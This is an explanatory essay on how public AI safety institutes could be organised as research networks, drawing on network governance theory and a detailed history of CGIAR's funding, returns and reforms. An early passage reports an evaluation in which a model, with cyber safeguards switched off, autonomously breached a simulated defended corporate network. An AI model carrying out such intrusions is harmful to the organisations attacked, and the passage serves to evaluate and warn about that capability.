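# Distributed research networks and the design of public AI safety institutes

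## What is a networked public AI safety institute?

An AI safety institute is a public body that evaluates advanced AI systems or develops methods for evaluating them. An evaluation is an empirical test of what a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards prevent misuse. The British and American governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at an AI safety summit in the UK. TIME reported that they wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves. Other governments followed. The institutes' names vary, and some have changed; the British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models, study ways to reduce the risks, and work with AI developers and other governments.

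An institute is networked when it does this work jointly with organisations that keep their own management and staff. Those organisations are the network's members, and the body that coordinates them is its hub.

In November 2026 AISI tested whether a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into a simulation of a well-defended company network without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier simulated networks, or cyber ranges, this one, Zero Energy, had no weak route for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 in model usage. Its predecessor,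 GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

Of the government's decisions, this test is most relevant to what the NCSC should tell British organisations about defending themselves. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" and told them to reassess their resilience. The agency also drew on what it had seen over the previous year, so the test was not the only basis for the warning. Still, the case for urgent advice would have been weaker if all three models had failed.

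The same result would be a poor guide to some other decisions, such as whether the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra was too dangerous to sell. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the 12 successes measure what GPT-6.2 Astra can do without them rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do. A minister making that decision would need another test with the safeguards on.

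### Networks at two levels

Institutes form networks internationally and, in some countries, at home.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), known until late 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed its founding document, the Seoul Statement, and were possible members, but *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the US government named Kenya as the last of the initial ten that September.

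The members held their first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. According to a fact sheet on the Network's launch from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, members were to harmonise their approaches and "minimize duplication of resources". They chose four areas for joint work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development.

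The UK has coordinated the Network since December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this role broadly as helping to shape work on rigorous measurement, but in practice much of it is drafting. In February 2026, AISI committed in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* to turning the members' shared learning into detailed guidance. The Network completed its first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul that July.

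The coordinator has no authority over the other nine members, so it cannot order them to run a test, adopt a scoring method or publish a result. In their founding mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as technical organisations and the Network as a forum. Each member answers to its own government and chooses how far to follow the common guidance. Members can also work in smaller groups. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

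The ten members differ widely in funding and legal role. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think tank's survey from 2024, put the UK institute's initial funding at over £100 million and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024/25. Canada had set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. These figures are now old, but differences on that scale affect which institutes can build a range like Zero Energy and which have to borrow one. The EU's member, the AI Office, enforces the EU's AI Act, while most of the others did research and gave advice. CFG thought that being both a regulator and a safety institute might make it harder for the AI Office to win the trust of AI companies, which have reason to be careful about what they show to a regulator.

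The national networks exist because much of the necessary expertise was already in other public bodies. To find out whether a model could help someone build a radiological weapon, a government needs experts on such weapons, and few of them work in a new AI institute. The US government therefore set up a taskforce in 2024, led by its institute, with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. France placed its AI evaluation centre under two existing organisations, Inria (the national computer science institute) and LNE (the national measurement and testing laboratory).

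A finding may thus pass through two networks before it reaches an official in another country. When two American agencies disagree about a test, someone above them can in principle settle the matter, but nobody has that authority over the ten members of the Network.

### Three ways to govern a network

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) is the standard account in public administration of how organisations without a common boss run things together. It covers networks of at least three legally independent organisations that have a collective goal as well as goals of their own. Its examples include mental health services, firms in the wood industry and the development of Rotterdam harbour. It distinguishes three forms of governance.

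Under shared governance, the members run the network together, meeting to make decisions and dividing the tasks among themselves without a separate office. Under a lead organisation, one member coordinates the main activities and decisions while continuing its own work, as a hospital may do for the clinics around it. The third form, which Provan and Kenis call a network administrative organisation, is a separate body that only governs the network. It may be one person, or an office with a director, staff and a board on which members sit.

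No form is best everywhere. Provan and Kenis expect each to work under particular conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for network-level skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderately widespread | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

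Shared governance requires trust throughout the network, so that every member can rely on every other, and not just trust between some pairs of members. A network run by a lead organisation can work with less widespread trust because each member deals mostly with the lead.

Networks become harder to run as they grow because the number of relationships rises faster than the number of members. Six organisations form 15 pairs, while ten form 45. Provan and Kenis suggest, as a rough guide, that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight members, and that distance makes a large group even harder to run.

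Network-level skills are abilities that the joint work requires and that individual members may lack, such as quality control, resolving conflicts or dealing with a demanding funder. The more one member's work depends on another's, the more of these skills the network needs. A lead organisation may have the wrong skills and be reluctant to pay for others, while a separate body can hire people with the right ones.

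Each form also has a typical way of going wrong. Members who share governance tend to start out keen and then tire of it, until a few do most of the work. A lead organisation is quicker and outsiders take it more seriously, but the other members may lose commitment as the network starts to serve the lead's own needs. A separate body balances efficiency and participation, but members may come to see it as bureaucracy.

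Provan and Kenis derived their conditions from earlier literature and their own observation of networks, and put them forward as theoretical propositions. Researchers have since widely adopted their vocabulary, but the conditions still need more testing. They are better used as a checklist than as a rule for choosing a form of governance.

The Network is an awkward case on that list. One member does some of the governing and leaves the rest to the others, an arrangement that Provan and Kenis place between shared governance and a lead organisation. Ten members on five continents are probably too many for shared governance alone. If the members want compatible results, their work is also highly interdependent, which favours a separate body with technical staff. But that body would need fairly broad trust and agreement on goals, and a regulator in Brussels and a research directorate in London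 may not want the same things from a test. The ten governments would also have to agree to such a body, since no one could impose it on them.

### Four problems and two standards

Four things can go wrong in a research network whatever its form.

Coordination is poor when members whose work should fit together have not agreed on who does what, when, or by which method. Duplication is repeated work that adds no knowledge. It is easily confused with replication, in which another team deliberately repeats a test to check the result. Two institutes duplicate work if they each spend five months building much the same cyber range because neither knew of the other's plans. Rerunning one institute's range on the same model to check whether a result of 12 successes out of 12 holds up is replication, and may be worth the cost.

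Funding capture is the control of a research agenda or its findings by those who supply money or other resources. In AI research, access to models is an important resource. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and with its safeguards off, which an institute can hardly do without the developer's cooperation. Nothing suggests that OpenAI influenced the findings, but a company that can grant such access can also refuse it or allow only some kinds of test. It can therefore influence an institute's research without funding it.

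Agenda drift is a gradual change in what an organisation works on that no one chose on its merits. It happens when an institute takes on one convenient project after another and, some years later, is doing very different work. A government's open decision to move its institute from one subject to another is not drift, even if the decision is a bad one.

Two standards help in judging whether a network is avoiding these problems. The first is coherence, which means that results can be compared and combined. Suppose a second institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy but stopped each run after ten hours. AISI's median successful run took 15.4 hours, so at least half of the new runs would probably fail. Anyone who saw only the two success rates would conclude that the institutes disagreed about the model, when they had only set different time limits. AISI's *International evaluation best practice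 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Network's July 2026 guidance, which covers such mismatches in the settings under which a model produces its answers and in the criteria for scoring them.

Work is policy-relevant if its result could change a named decision. INESIA, the French institute, similarly advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power or access to establish first which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. A test that leaves policy unchanged may still have been relevant if a different result would have changed it.

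A network's results can be comparable across institutes or useful to officials without being both. Ten institutes could produce perfectly comparable scores on a benchmark that is no use to any official. Zero Energy is relevant to a real decision, but a single institute's test cannot show whether others would have obtained the same result.

CGIAR, a federation of international agricultural research centres founded in 1971, is a useful comparison because its centres keep their own management and staff but depend on shared funders and a shared hub. It has also existed for more than fifty years, long enough for slow problems such as agenda drift to show. Crop research differs from testing commercial AI models in speed, secrecy and dependence on private companies, so each lesson from CGIAR must be checked against those differences before it is applied to AI institutes.

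## How did CGIAR begin, and what did it achieve?

CGIAR grew out of four research centres that two American charities, the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations, set up in the 1960s. Rockefeller had run a crop research programme in Mexico since 1943 and wanted to extend its work on wheat to rice, the main food in most of Asia. It had the scientists but not the money, while Ford had money and experience of rural development in Asia but did no biological research there. In 1960 the two foundations opened the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines. Ford paid for the buildings, and Rockefeller paid the running costs and supplied the scientific expertise.

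In 1966 the Mexican programme became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT, from its Spanish initials), and in 1967 the foundations established centres for tropical agriculture in Nigeria (IITA) and Colombia (CIAT). Alex McCalla, an agricultural economist who later held several senior posts in CGIAR, describes the plan behind the centres in *CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?* (McCalla, 2014). IRRI and CIMMYT were to breed higher-yielding rice, wheat and maize, which together supplied over half of the world's calories. IITA and CIAT were to study the complicated small farms on which many poor people in the tropics depended.

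The centres soon cost more than the foundations were willing to pay. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) reprints an extract in which Warren Baum, who later chaired CGIAR, describes this. For 1968, each foundation set a ceiling of $750,000 per centre, or $3 million in all. By 1971 the four centres' core budgets came to $10 million, and the forecast for 1975 was $16 million.

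At first the foundations approached other donors one at a time. This was slow, and the donors had their own interests. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) gave IRRI $400,000 in 1968 but required it to spend 80% of the money on American goods and services. Canada's aid agency wanted to support IRRI in 1969, but the Canadian government refused. Unsold Canadian wheat was piling up, and ministers did not want to ask Parliament for money to help other countries grow food.

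In October 1969 Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, proposed a joint effort to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN Development Programme. After a series of conferences, the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR) held its first meeting in May 1971. According to the CGIAR Fund Office's *The CGIAR at 40*, an official history, the founders preferred "consultative group" to "consortium" because it implied less formal commitments from donors. McCalla reports that the group started with 11 donors, $15 million and four centres, while Alston and his co-authors count 16 donors and $20.2 million.

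### The yearly cycle

CGIAR was at first an informal forum with no power over its centres, each of which had its own board. Each year, every centre proposed a research programme and a budget. The Technical Advisory Committee (TAC), a panel of independent experts, advised the donors on the quality of the centres' work and on gaps in the research. The donors discussed the proposals together, but each then decided which centres to fund and how much to give. The World Bank gave last, to fill the funding gaps the other donors had left.

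Suppose a centre needed $5 million for a programme that TAC had endorsed, and the other donors pledged $4.4 million. The Bank could add the missing $600,000. A donor that disliked the programme could withhold its money, but the centre did not have to change its plans as long as the Bank could make up the difference.

McCalla sums up the design in three principles: independent centres, independent donors and independent scientific advice. Donors found it easier to join because nobody could set them a quota or put their money into a common pool. The centres' own directors hired the scientists and ran the research. Few of the donors' representatives were scientists, and the Technical Advisory Committee (TAC) gave them advice that did not come from the centres asking for money. Half of TAC's members came from developing countries, and all served as individuals.

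Together, the principles let aid agencies pay for research without running it. An aid official could decide whether a government would support IRRI, but not which rice IRRI's breeders should cross. For this to work, the money had to come without conditions. McCalla gives much of the credit to the World Bank and USAID, whose long-term commitments sometimes covered as much as 35% of the system's costs. Alston and his co-authors estimate that about three-quarters of funding was unrestricted until the early 1980s, after which donors increasingly tied their money to particular projects.

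The protection was never complete. McCalla himself reports that the early successes with wheat and rice made new donors much keener on breeding single crops than on studying whole farms. IITA and CIAT abandoned promising work on farming systems and became crop centres like the other two. The centres knew what donors liked to fund, so no official had to order the change.

The Bank also could not fill every funding gap. In 1981 the centres' budgets came to $156 million, while donors seemed likely to pledge less than $138 million. The donors could not agree on even a temporary finance committee, so they left TAC, which had advised on what work was worth doing, to also decide whose budget to cut.

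### What a lasting research organisation needs

McCalla argues that a research organisation needs three things to last and do good work. The first is a stable home for its scientists, with colleagues and leaders who recruit them, train them and reward good research. The second is a working research platform, meaning the laboratories, experimental fields, gene banks, computers and technical staff that the research requires. The third is stable core funding, which the organisation can spend on its own priorities and standing costs and which does not end with a particular project.

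The third condition supports the other two. A grant may pay for a three-year trial, but someone also has to pay to keep the laboratory open before and after it. Universities use tuition fees, state subsidies and endowments for this, and commercial research firms build the cost into their profit margins. McCalla knows of no good research organisation that has thrived for long on temporary project money alone. He does not object to projects, but thinks an organisation should meet all three conditions first.

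This is McCalla's judgement as a former chair of both TAC and the CIMMYT board, not the result of a comparative study. It is still a useful test for other research bodies. An AI safety institute may have permanent staff and a secure budget but lack a secure platform, because it needs access to private companies' models.

### Wheat, rice and the economic returns

The early centres are best known for breeding semi-dwarf wheat and rice. These plants have short, stiff stems, so they can carry heavy heads of grain without falling over when farmers use more fertiliser. In Mexico, Norman Borlaug's team bred short wheats using genes from Japan, and farmers began growing them in the early 1960s. Mexican yields doubled in seven years. Pakistan's wheat harvest grew by about 80% between 1966 and 1971. IRRI released its first semi-dwarf rice, IR8, in 1966, and within five years high-yielding varieties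 covered 43% of the rice area of the Philippines and 10% of India's.

Breeding continued to bring benefits over the following decades. *The impacts of CGIAR research* (Renkow and Byerlee, 2010) reviews the evidence published since 2000, including a large study of ten food crops by Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin. By 1998, improved varieties covered 65% of the land under these crops in developing countries, and 60% of that area had varieties with some CGIAR ancestry. Using a model, Evenson and Mark Rosegrant estimated that without CGIAR's breeding, world food production would have been 4–5% lower and 13–15 million more children would have been malnourished.

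Economists usually express the value of such research as a benefit-cost ratio. They estimate the benefits over many years, mostly from larger harvests and lower costs, and divide them by the cost of the research. Both are in present values, so a dollar of benefit in twenty years counts for less than a dollar today. A ratio above 1 means the benefits exceed the cost.

The largest collection of these estimates is the one by Alston, Pardey and Rao. They gathered the published studies of CGIAR research and of public research by developing countries' own institutes, and converted the results to a common measure. After excluding unsuitable estimates, they had the following:

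| | CGIAR research | National research in developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 78 | 144 |
| Estimates | 203 | 577 |
| Median ratio | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Mean ratio | 26.3 | 23.9 |
| Predicted ratio from a statistical model | 12.0 | 9.9 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few estimates are enormous. Estimates for CGIAR range from 0.6, for a project that lost money, to 230. The last row comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the studies, such as crop and evaluation method. For CGIAR, the 95% confidence interval is 9.0 to 15.8. Alston and colleagues conclude that each dollar spent on CGIAR research has brought benefits worth roughly ten dollars.

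The work was commissioned by the Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, which calls itself an advocacy organisation in the foreword to a summary, *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020). That is a reason to look closely at the methods, though not to dismiss the result. The economists later published the same overall figure in an academic journal article, *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2022).

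### Three objections to the figures

Evaluators may choose projects they already know succeeded. If so, the evaluated projects are typically better than CGIAR's projects as a whole. A stricter method compares the total benefits that economists have measured with everything CGIAR has spent, including spending on failures and on work that nobody evaluated.

David Raitzer and Timothy Kelley compared CGIAR's benefits with its total cost in a 2008 study that Renkow and Byerlee describe. They rated the available evaluations for qualities such as open methods and a plausible account of what would have happened without the research. Depending on how strict they were, the benefits came to between $14 billion and $120 billion, and even the lowest figure was about twice the total cost. Alston and colleagues made a similar calculation with nine studies of very successful crop varieties. They credited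 CGIAR with a quarter of the benefits, compared that share with its total spending from 1960 to 2010, and got a benefit-cost ratio of 7.5.

This deals with the choice of projects but not with errors inside the evaluations. Alston and his co-authors suspect that many published ratios are too high, because the models assume that research pays off too quickly or ignore knowledge that came from other countries and private firms. A study by Alejandro Nin-Pratt and Eduardo Magalhães that allowed for longer delays and outside knowledge found an average ratio of about 4 for public agricultural research in 71 countries. The evidence that CGIAR's research paid for itself is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact figure, including ten to one.

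National research institutes also deserve part of the credit. They often crossed CGIAR's plants with local ones, tested the results and released the varieties that farmers grew. Economists have to divide the benefits by rules of thumb, such as how much of a variety's parentage came from a CGIAR centre. In one set of estimates, IRRI's share of the $3.6 billion gain from rice improvement in India ranges from 12% to 64%, depending on the rule. Alston and his co-authors likewise assumed a share for CGIAR in their nine-study calculation, which they set at a quarter. Had they assumed a tenth, the ratio would have been about 3.

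The gains are also concentrated in a few crops and places. Raitzer and Kelley traced 47% of the benefits to rice breeding and 31% to wheat breeding. Sub-Saharan Africa received about 41% of CGIAR's spending, but a 2006 review by Mywish Maredia and Raitzer found benefit-cost ratios of 1.1 to 1.6 there, even with projected future benefits included. On the strictest assumptions, and with only past benefits counted, costs slightly exceeded benefits. Renkow and Byerlee point to more recent successes with maize, beans and cowpeas that would improve the African figures.

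Far less evidence exists for CGIAR's other research. Of the 203 estimates that Alston and colleagues used, 188 concern crops, five concern natural resources and nine concern policy. Renkow and Byerlee found good returns from individual policy projects, but their combined measured benefits were less than CGIAR had spent on policy research. Part of the gap may exist because policy benefits are hard to measure. In Kenya, for example, research by CGIAR's livestock centre helped to legalise small-scale milk selling, with estimated benefits of $44 million to $283 million. Estimating those benefits requires guessing what the Kenyan government would have done without the research, and when.

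AI evaluations are more like the Kenyan study than a new rice variety, because they produce information that officials may or may not use. The high returns to plant breeding are therefore a poor guide to the value of an AI institute's work.

### Did the network make the difference?

High returns to CGIAR's research do not show that its structure was responsible for them. The first semi-dwarf wheats and the rice variety IR8 came from programmes funded by two foundations, five or more years before CGIAR existed. Donors joined CGIAR partly because those programmes had succeeded.

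The comparison with national research does not favour the network either, since the difference between the ratios in the table is too small to be statistically significant. One might expect CGIAR's ratios to be clearly higher if a federation of independent international centres were a much better way to organise research. But this is only weak evidence against the structure, because the two groups of studies cover different work and many CGIAR projects were run jointly with national institutes. Alston and his co-authors warn against concluding that national research could replace CGIAR's, because the centres develop technologies that many countries can use but that no single country has enough reason to pay for.

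A proper test would compare the same centres under different arrangements, such as one central management or no common forum, but none of these studies does that. Evenson and Rosegrant's model removes CGIAR's contribution to breeding altogether, so it cannot separate the value of the scientists' work from the value of how CGIAR organised it.

The evidence for the original structure is stronger on funding. Investment in the centres rose from $21 million in 1972 to $141 million in 1980, far more than Ford and Rockefeller could have paid, and the number of centres grew from four to 13. Agriculture was popular with aid agencies in those years, so the structure does not explain all of the growth. But it let governments support research abroad without designing it themselves or handing control of their money to a common fund.

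Nor do high returns mean that the centres worked together efficiently, since a network can waste a fifth of its budget and still earn a high return. Suppose the centres spend $10 million on research that brings benefits of $100 million, but $2 million of the spending goes on needlessly repeating one another's work. Without that repetition, they could have had the same benefits for $8 million, and the ratio of benefits to costs would have been 12.5 instead of 10.

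## Why has CGIAR been hard to coordinate?

Since the early 1990s, CGIAR's donors have tried several times to close or combine research centres, and most of the attempts have failed. CGIAR grew from 13 centres to 18 between 1987 and 1991. Two mergers and one closure reduced the number to 15 by 2004, and the 2026 charter still lists the same 15. Meanwhile, reforms have added a long series of joint programmes, councils, boards and offices around the centres.

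The main obstacle was that the centres were legally independent. Each had its own board and its own agreement with its host country's government, while CGIAR itself had no legal existence for almost four decades. Donors could stop paying for a centre but could not order it to merge or close. The chair of CGIAR, by custom a vice-president of the World Bank, set the agenda for the donors' meetings and announced when they had reached a consensus, but had no other formal power.

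### The 1994 options paper

After the expansion, many donors worried that CGIAR had too many centres. In late 1993 they asked TAC, their committee of independent experts, to give them options for changing the structure the following year.

McCalla, who chaired TAC at the time, is the main source for what happened next. In December 1993 CGIAR's incoming chair, Ismail Serageldin, heard about the work and ordered TAC to stop. McCalla refused, because TAC took instructions only from the donors as a group. In April 1994 Serageldin told a meeting of most of the donors that he had a plan to raise more money, and that a debate about closing centres would undermine it. The World Bank was ready to contribute an extra $20 million if other donors matched it.

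The donors let TAC present a general framework but asked it to set aside its specific proposals, which they never returned to. TAC had drafted three options. One would have ended support for three centres and closed the headquarters of two more. Another would have consolidated the 18 centres into ten, and the third would have created ten new bodies from parts of the existing centres. TAC collected the drafts and shredded all but three copies. McCalla believes that only his own copy survives and feels bound not to release it, so readers cannot check his summary against the text.

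Serageldin's campaign reached its target, partly because centres and donors could count money for existing special projects as new core funding. In the same period the World Bank, which had held back all its money to fill funding gaps, began giving some of it first. Filling gaps had been the main way to ensure that the work TAC recommended was funded. Without it, McCalla argues, CGIAR's research programme was just the sum of what 18 centres separately decided to do.

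Centres could still merge if they agreed to. In 1994 two livestock centres, in Nairobi and Addis Ababa, became the International Livestock Research Institute (ILRI). Both boards voted to disband after four years, two external reviews, a strategy paper from TAC, a working group and a task force. McCalla thinks the merger worked because the scientific case was good and the donors had clearly made up their minds before the boards had to act. A small network for banana research also joined a larger centre that year, under some pressure from donors.

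### New programmes instead of mergers

With restructuring off the agenda, CGIAR tried to coordinate the centres through joint programmes. It started four in 1994, on subjects that no single centre covered, and eventually had about 20, each with its own administration. CGIAR's website still listed 13 of them in 2012.

In 1998 an external review proposed turning CGIAR into a single corporation, with one board, one chief executive and the centres as divisions. The donors rejected this. The centres, afraid that someone else would reorganise them, offered to form a federation to handle their common business. By the time the federation proposal came up for discussion, CGIAR had a new chair, Ian Johnson. He took it off the agenda after two of the first three donors to speak raised serious questions.

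Johnson preferred what he called Challenge Programs, large research projects involving many institutions. They were supposed to attract new money, and centres that could not or would not take part were expected to gradually disappear. The first, on water and food, raised at least $25 million from an existing donor, which drew on a different budget. Then that donor's government changed its priorities, and the programme had to compete with the centres for their existing funding. A programme to breed more nutritious crops did better and brought in a donor that became one of CGIAR's largest.

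The only centre to close was ISNAR, which advised national research institutes from The Hague. Donors cut its funding after a critical review in 2002, but even then they could only "request" that its board dissolve it. ISNAR closed in 2004. McCalla thinks the process was handled so badly that it probably made later restructuring harder.

A larger merger nearly happened soon afterwards. In 2003, IRRI, the rice centre, and CIMMYT, the wheat and maize centre, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to lead a review of closer cooperation. The review recommended a single board as a step towards full integration. CIMMYT's board agreed, but IRRI's board, whose membership had changed during the talks, refused in 2005. McCalla, who chaired CIMMYT's board at the time, believes that a merger would have led to others, because two forestry centres were also in talks and two dryland centres had planned a joint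 board meeting. Nobody can know whether those talks would have succeeded.

### The Consortium and the Fund

In 2007 and 2008 the prices of wheat and maize tripled, and governments began to talk of doubling CGIAR's budget. Many people in CGIAR thought a more centralised organisation would be more likely to get the money. In late 2008, the donors met in Maputo and approved a reform that separated the organisations doing research from those funding it.

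The centres formed a Consortium with a board, a chief executive and an office, and the donors formed a Fund with a council and its own office. The Fund was to finance large research programmes that each involved several centres, such as one on forests and another on climate change. The Consortium would sign a performance contract with the Fund for each programme, and the centres would answer to the Consortium for their part of the work.

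Coordination was weakest between the Consortium and the centres. McCalla found nothing in the Consortium's constitution that obviously transferred the centres' authority over their finances or governance. If, for example, a maize programme fell behind because a centre had moved its breeders to a better-paid project for a single donor, the Consortium might withhold some programme money, but it could not move the breeders back or dismiss the director responsible.

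The reform also left all 15 centres and their boards in place and added about as many research programmes, each of which needed managers and advisers. Two forestry centres shared the work of one programme. When McCalla finished his account in 2012, he thought it was too early to judge the results, but the hoped-for money had not arrived and cash-flow problems seemed to be getting worse. In 2016 the centres and funders replaced the Consortium with a System Council, which would set the strategy, and a System Organization with its own board, which would coordinate the centres. Funders dominated the Council, but developing countries also had seats.

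### McCalla's explanation

McCalla blames the repeated failures mainly on CGIAR being a voluntary association that decided by consensus. A small group with strong views could therefore stop a change that most members wanted. During the expansion, for example, TAC recommended a single centre for forestry and for trees on farms, but European donors insisted on a separate forestry centre and promised new money for it, which never came. The chair lacked the support to overrule them, so CGIAR ended up with two centres.

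The centres had strong reasons to resist reform and, after surviving decades of it, were skilled at doing so. The chairs were usually less persistent. Four people became chair between 1987 and 1994, and a new chair often dropped a predecessor's unfinished restructuring. Several chairs preferred to look for new money, which pleased everyone, because closing centres was certain to make enemies. When a reform left the centres unchanged, CGIAR added a programme or a governing body to deal with the remaining problems.

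McCalla knew the system unusually well, but he was a party to some of these disputes. Two of the missed opportunities he regrets are the plan that TAC drafted under his leadership and the merger that his board at CIMMYT supported. He says he is not a disinterested observer. The Gates Foundation, a CGIAR donor, paid for the work while he was its consultant, then chose not to publish the paper but allowed him to publish it.

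His account of why reforms stopped is stronger than his case for the reforms. He gives no figures for what the extra layers of administration cost, and no evidence that ten centres would have done better research than 18. And not everyone at the centres opposed consolidation. In December 2006 an anonymous paper circulated among the centres' board chairs. It proposed nine research bodies under as few as four boards.

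McCalla admires the independence that CGIAR's founders gave the centres, but the same independence that lets a centre refuse an aid official's project also lets it refuse a sensible merger. His answer was to pay centres to cooperate. Those that shared offices, staff or boards would receive more core funding, and those that saved money by combining their work could keep the savings and have the Fund match them.

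### One CGIAR

In November 2019 the System Council endorsed a more forceful approach called One CGIAR. CGIAR (2020) described a common board of eight to ten people who would run the System Organization and hold at least two-thirds of the votes on every centre's board. Reformers would then no longer have to persuade more than a dozen boards separately.

Under the plan, the centres' directors would report to a central executive team, initially of three people, which would consolidate the centres into "a small number of operational units". The plan aimed to double investment in CGIAR's research from its 2018 level, and to pool at least half of the money by the end of 2022 and at least 70% by the end of 2024.

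The reformers originally intended the common board to hold all the seats eventually, according to Morrow Sodali's *CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023), an independent review by a governance consultancy. Centres objected early on that this would conflict with their host-country agreements, and the reformers settled for two-thirds of them.

An Integration Framework Agreement then set out the centres' commitments, and the Council pressed their boards to sign it by the end of 2022. Twelve centres signed in February 2023, and ICRISAT, a dryland centre based in India, followed in October. The two forestry centres still had not signed in November. The agreement promised closer integration but reaffirmed that each centre was an independent legal entity, so the centres that the 2019 plan had meant to consolidate remained separate.

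Critics thought One CGIAR centralised too much and gave the funders too much say. Most of the centres have their headquarters in developing countries, whose governments provide legal status and tax exemptions and sometimes land, laboratories and gene banks. CGIAR does not count these contributions the way it counts cash. A representative of one host country told Morrow Sodali that the reform looked like "a hostile takeover". A former CGIAR leader complained that the process was "information, not consultation", because the Council had announced its plans and then asked for approval.

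### What the 2023 review found

The signatories to the integration agreement had commissioned the review to find out whether the common board was working. Morrow Sodali surveyed 145 people, including funders, board members, host-country representatives and staff, and interviewed 64. A third of those surveyed thought the new governance was fit for purpose, and 57% thought it was not.

The common board's members rarely used their majorities on centre boards. Most centre boards continued to decide by consensus, and the common members were reluctant to force a vote. Although they were appointed to speak for the whole of CGIAR, they also had a legal duty to put each centre's interests first when sitting on its board, so they could not vote to close a centre just because doing so would help the others.

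The common members also had too little time. Seven people were serving on 12 centre boards, which meant 24 meetings a year in addition to those of the central board. CGIAR had hired them for about 30 days a year, but one reported working 120, mostly on the affairs of individual centres. Centre board meetings shrank from two or three days to two or three hours, and some boards could not make decisions because too few common members attended.

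McCalla was largely right about funding. The pooled share grew but fell far short of the targets, and most of the centres' income still came from separate agreements with individual funders. Many interviewees asked why a centre should follow CGIAR's priorities when only 30% of its money came from pooled funding. Large centres could most easily ignore the hub because they were better at raising money elsewhere. But McCalla also put much of the blame on the lack of a central authority over the centres. One CGIAR came closer to creating one than any earlier reform, yet even a majority on every board did not produce the mergers he had wanted.

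The critics were right that the reform damaged trust. On a scale from −2 to 2, survey respondents gave an average of −0.29 to the statement that the new arrangements improved trust and respect. Morrow Sodali found a strong perception that funders, mainly from rich countries, had imposed the reform. It is less clear whether the reform centralised too much in practice, since the common board seldom overruled a centre. Interviewees feared that the reform was breaking host-country agreements, yet the statement that centre boards met their obligations under those agreements scored 0.55, one of the highest results in the survey. The reform did more obvious harm by leaving the centres' boards with less time and expertise to supervise their own organisations.

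One popular piece of centralisation was a common committee for audit, finance and risk, which served all the participating centres. Half of the ten highest-scoring statements in the survey concerned it. Some interviewees thought its oversight was better than any their centres had had before. Its members were less satisfied, and complained of too much work and too little support.

All of this is evidence about what people inside CGIAR thought of its governance. The review did not examine whether the research had changed in quality. Still, few of those consulted wanted to return to the old system, and some said centres now competed less and cooperated more.

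### The Board of June 2026

Morrow Sodali recommended enlarging the central board so that each member could serve on fewer centre boards. In CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC23* (2025), the Council's outgoing chair, Juergen Voegele, wrote that the centres "do not feel adequately represented" on the central board. That December, the Council went further than Morrow Sodali had recommended and decided to reverse the arrangement, giving the chairs of the centres' own boards most of the central board's seats.

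The new CGIAR Board took office on 15 June 2026 with 12 centre chairs and six independent members (CGIAR, 2026). This reverses the arrangement under One CGIAR, in which central board members sat on the centres' boards. The independent members may not belong to the board of any centre or funder.

The amended charter, which CGIAR (2026) issued for approval in May, also changed who appoints the independent members. The Council used to choose the central board's voting members. The Board now appoints its own independent members and only has to notify the Council, although the Council must agree to the general profile of skills and experience that the Board needs. The main powers are now as follows:

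| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Appointing the Board's independent members and CGIAR's executive director | The Board |
| Approving the joint research portfolio and the division of unrestricted pooled money | The Council, once the Board agrees |
| Withholding pooled money from a centre that breaks the rules | The Board, as far as funding agreements allow |
| Ending a centre's recognition as part of CGIAR | The Board, with two-thirds of the other centres |
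| Raising money outside the pooled fund | Each centre |
| Leaving CGIAR | Each centre, with a year's notice |
| Merging or closing a centre | The centre itself; the Board can only recommend it |

The centres got only partial control of the Board. The Board tries to decide by consensus, but a contested decision needs three-quarters of all potential votes. Some centres share a board, whose chair has one vote for each centre he or she represents. If all 15 centres are represented and no seat is vacant, the centres have 15 of the 21 votes. A contested decision needs 16, so they cannot pass one alone, and any six votes can block it.

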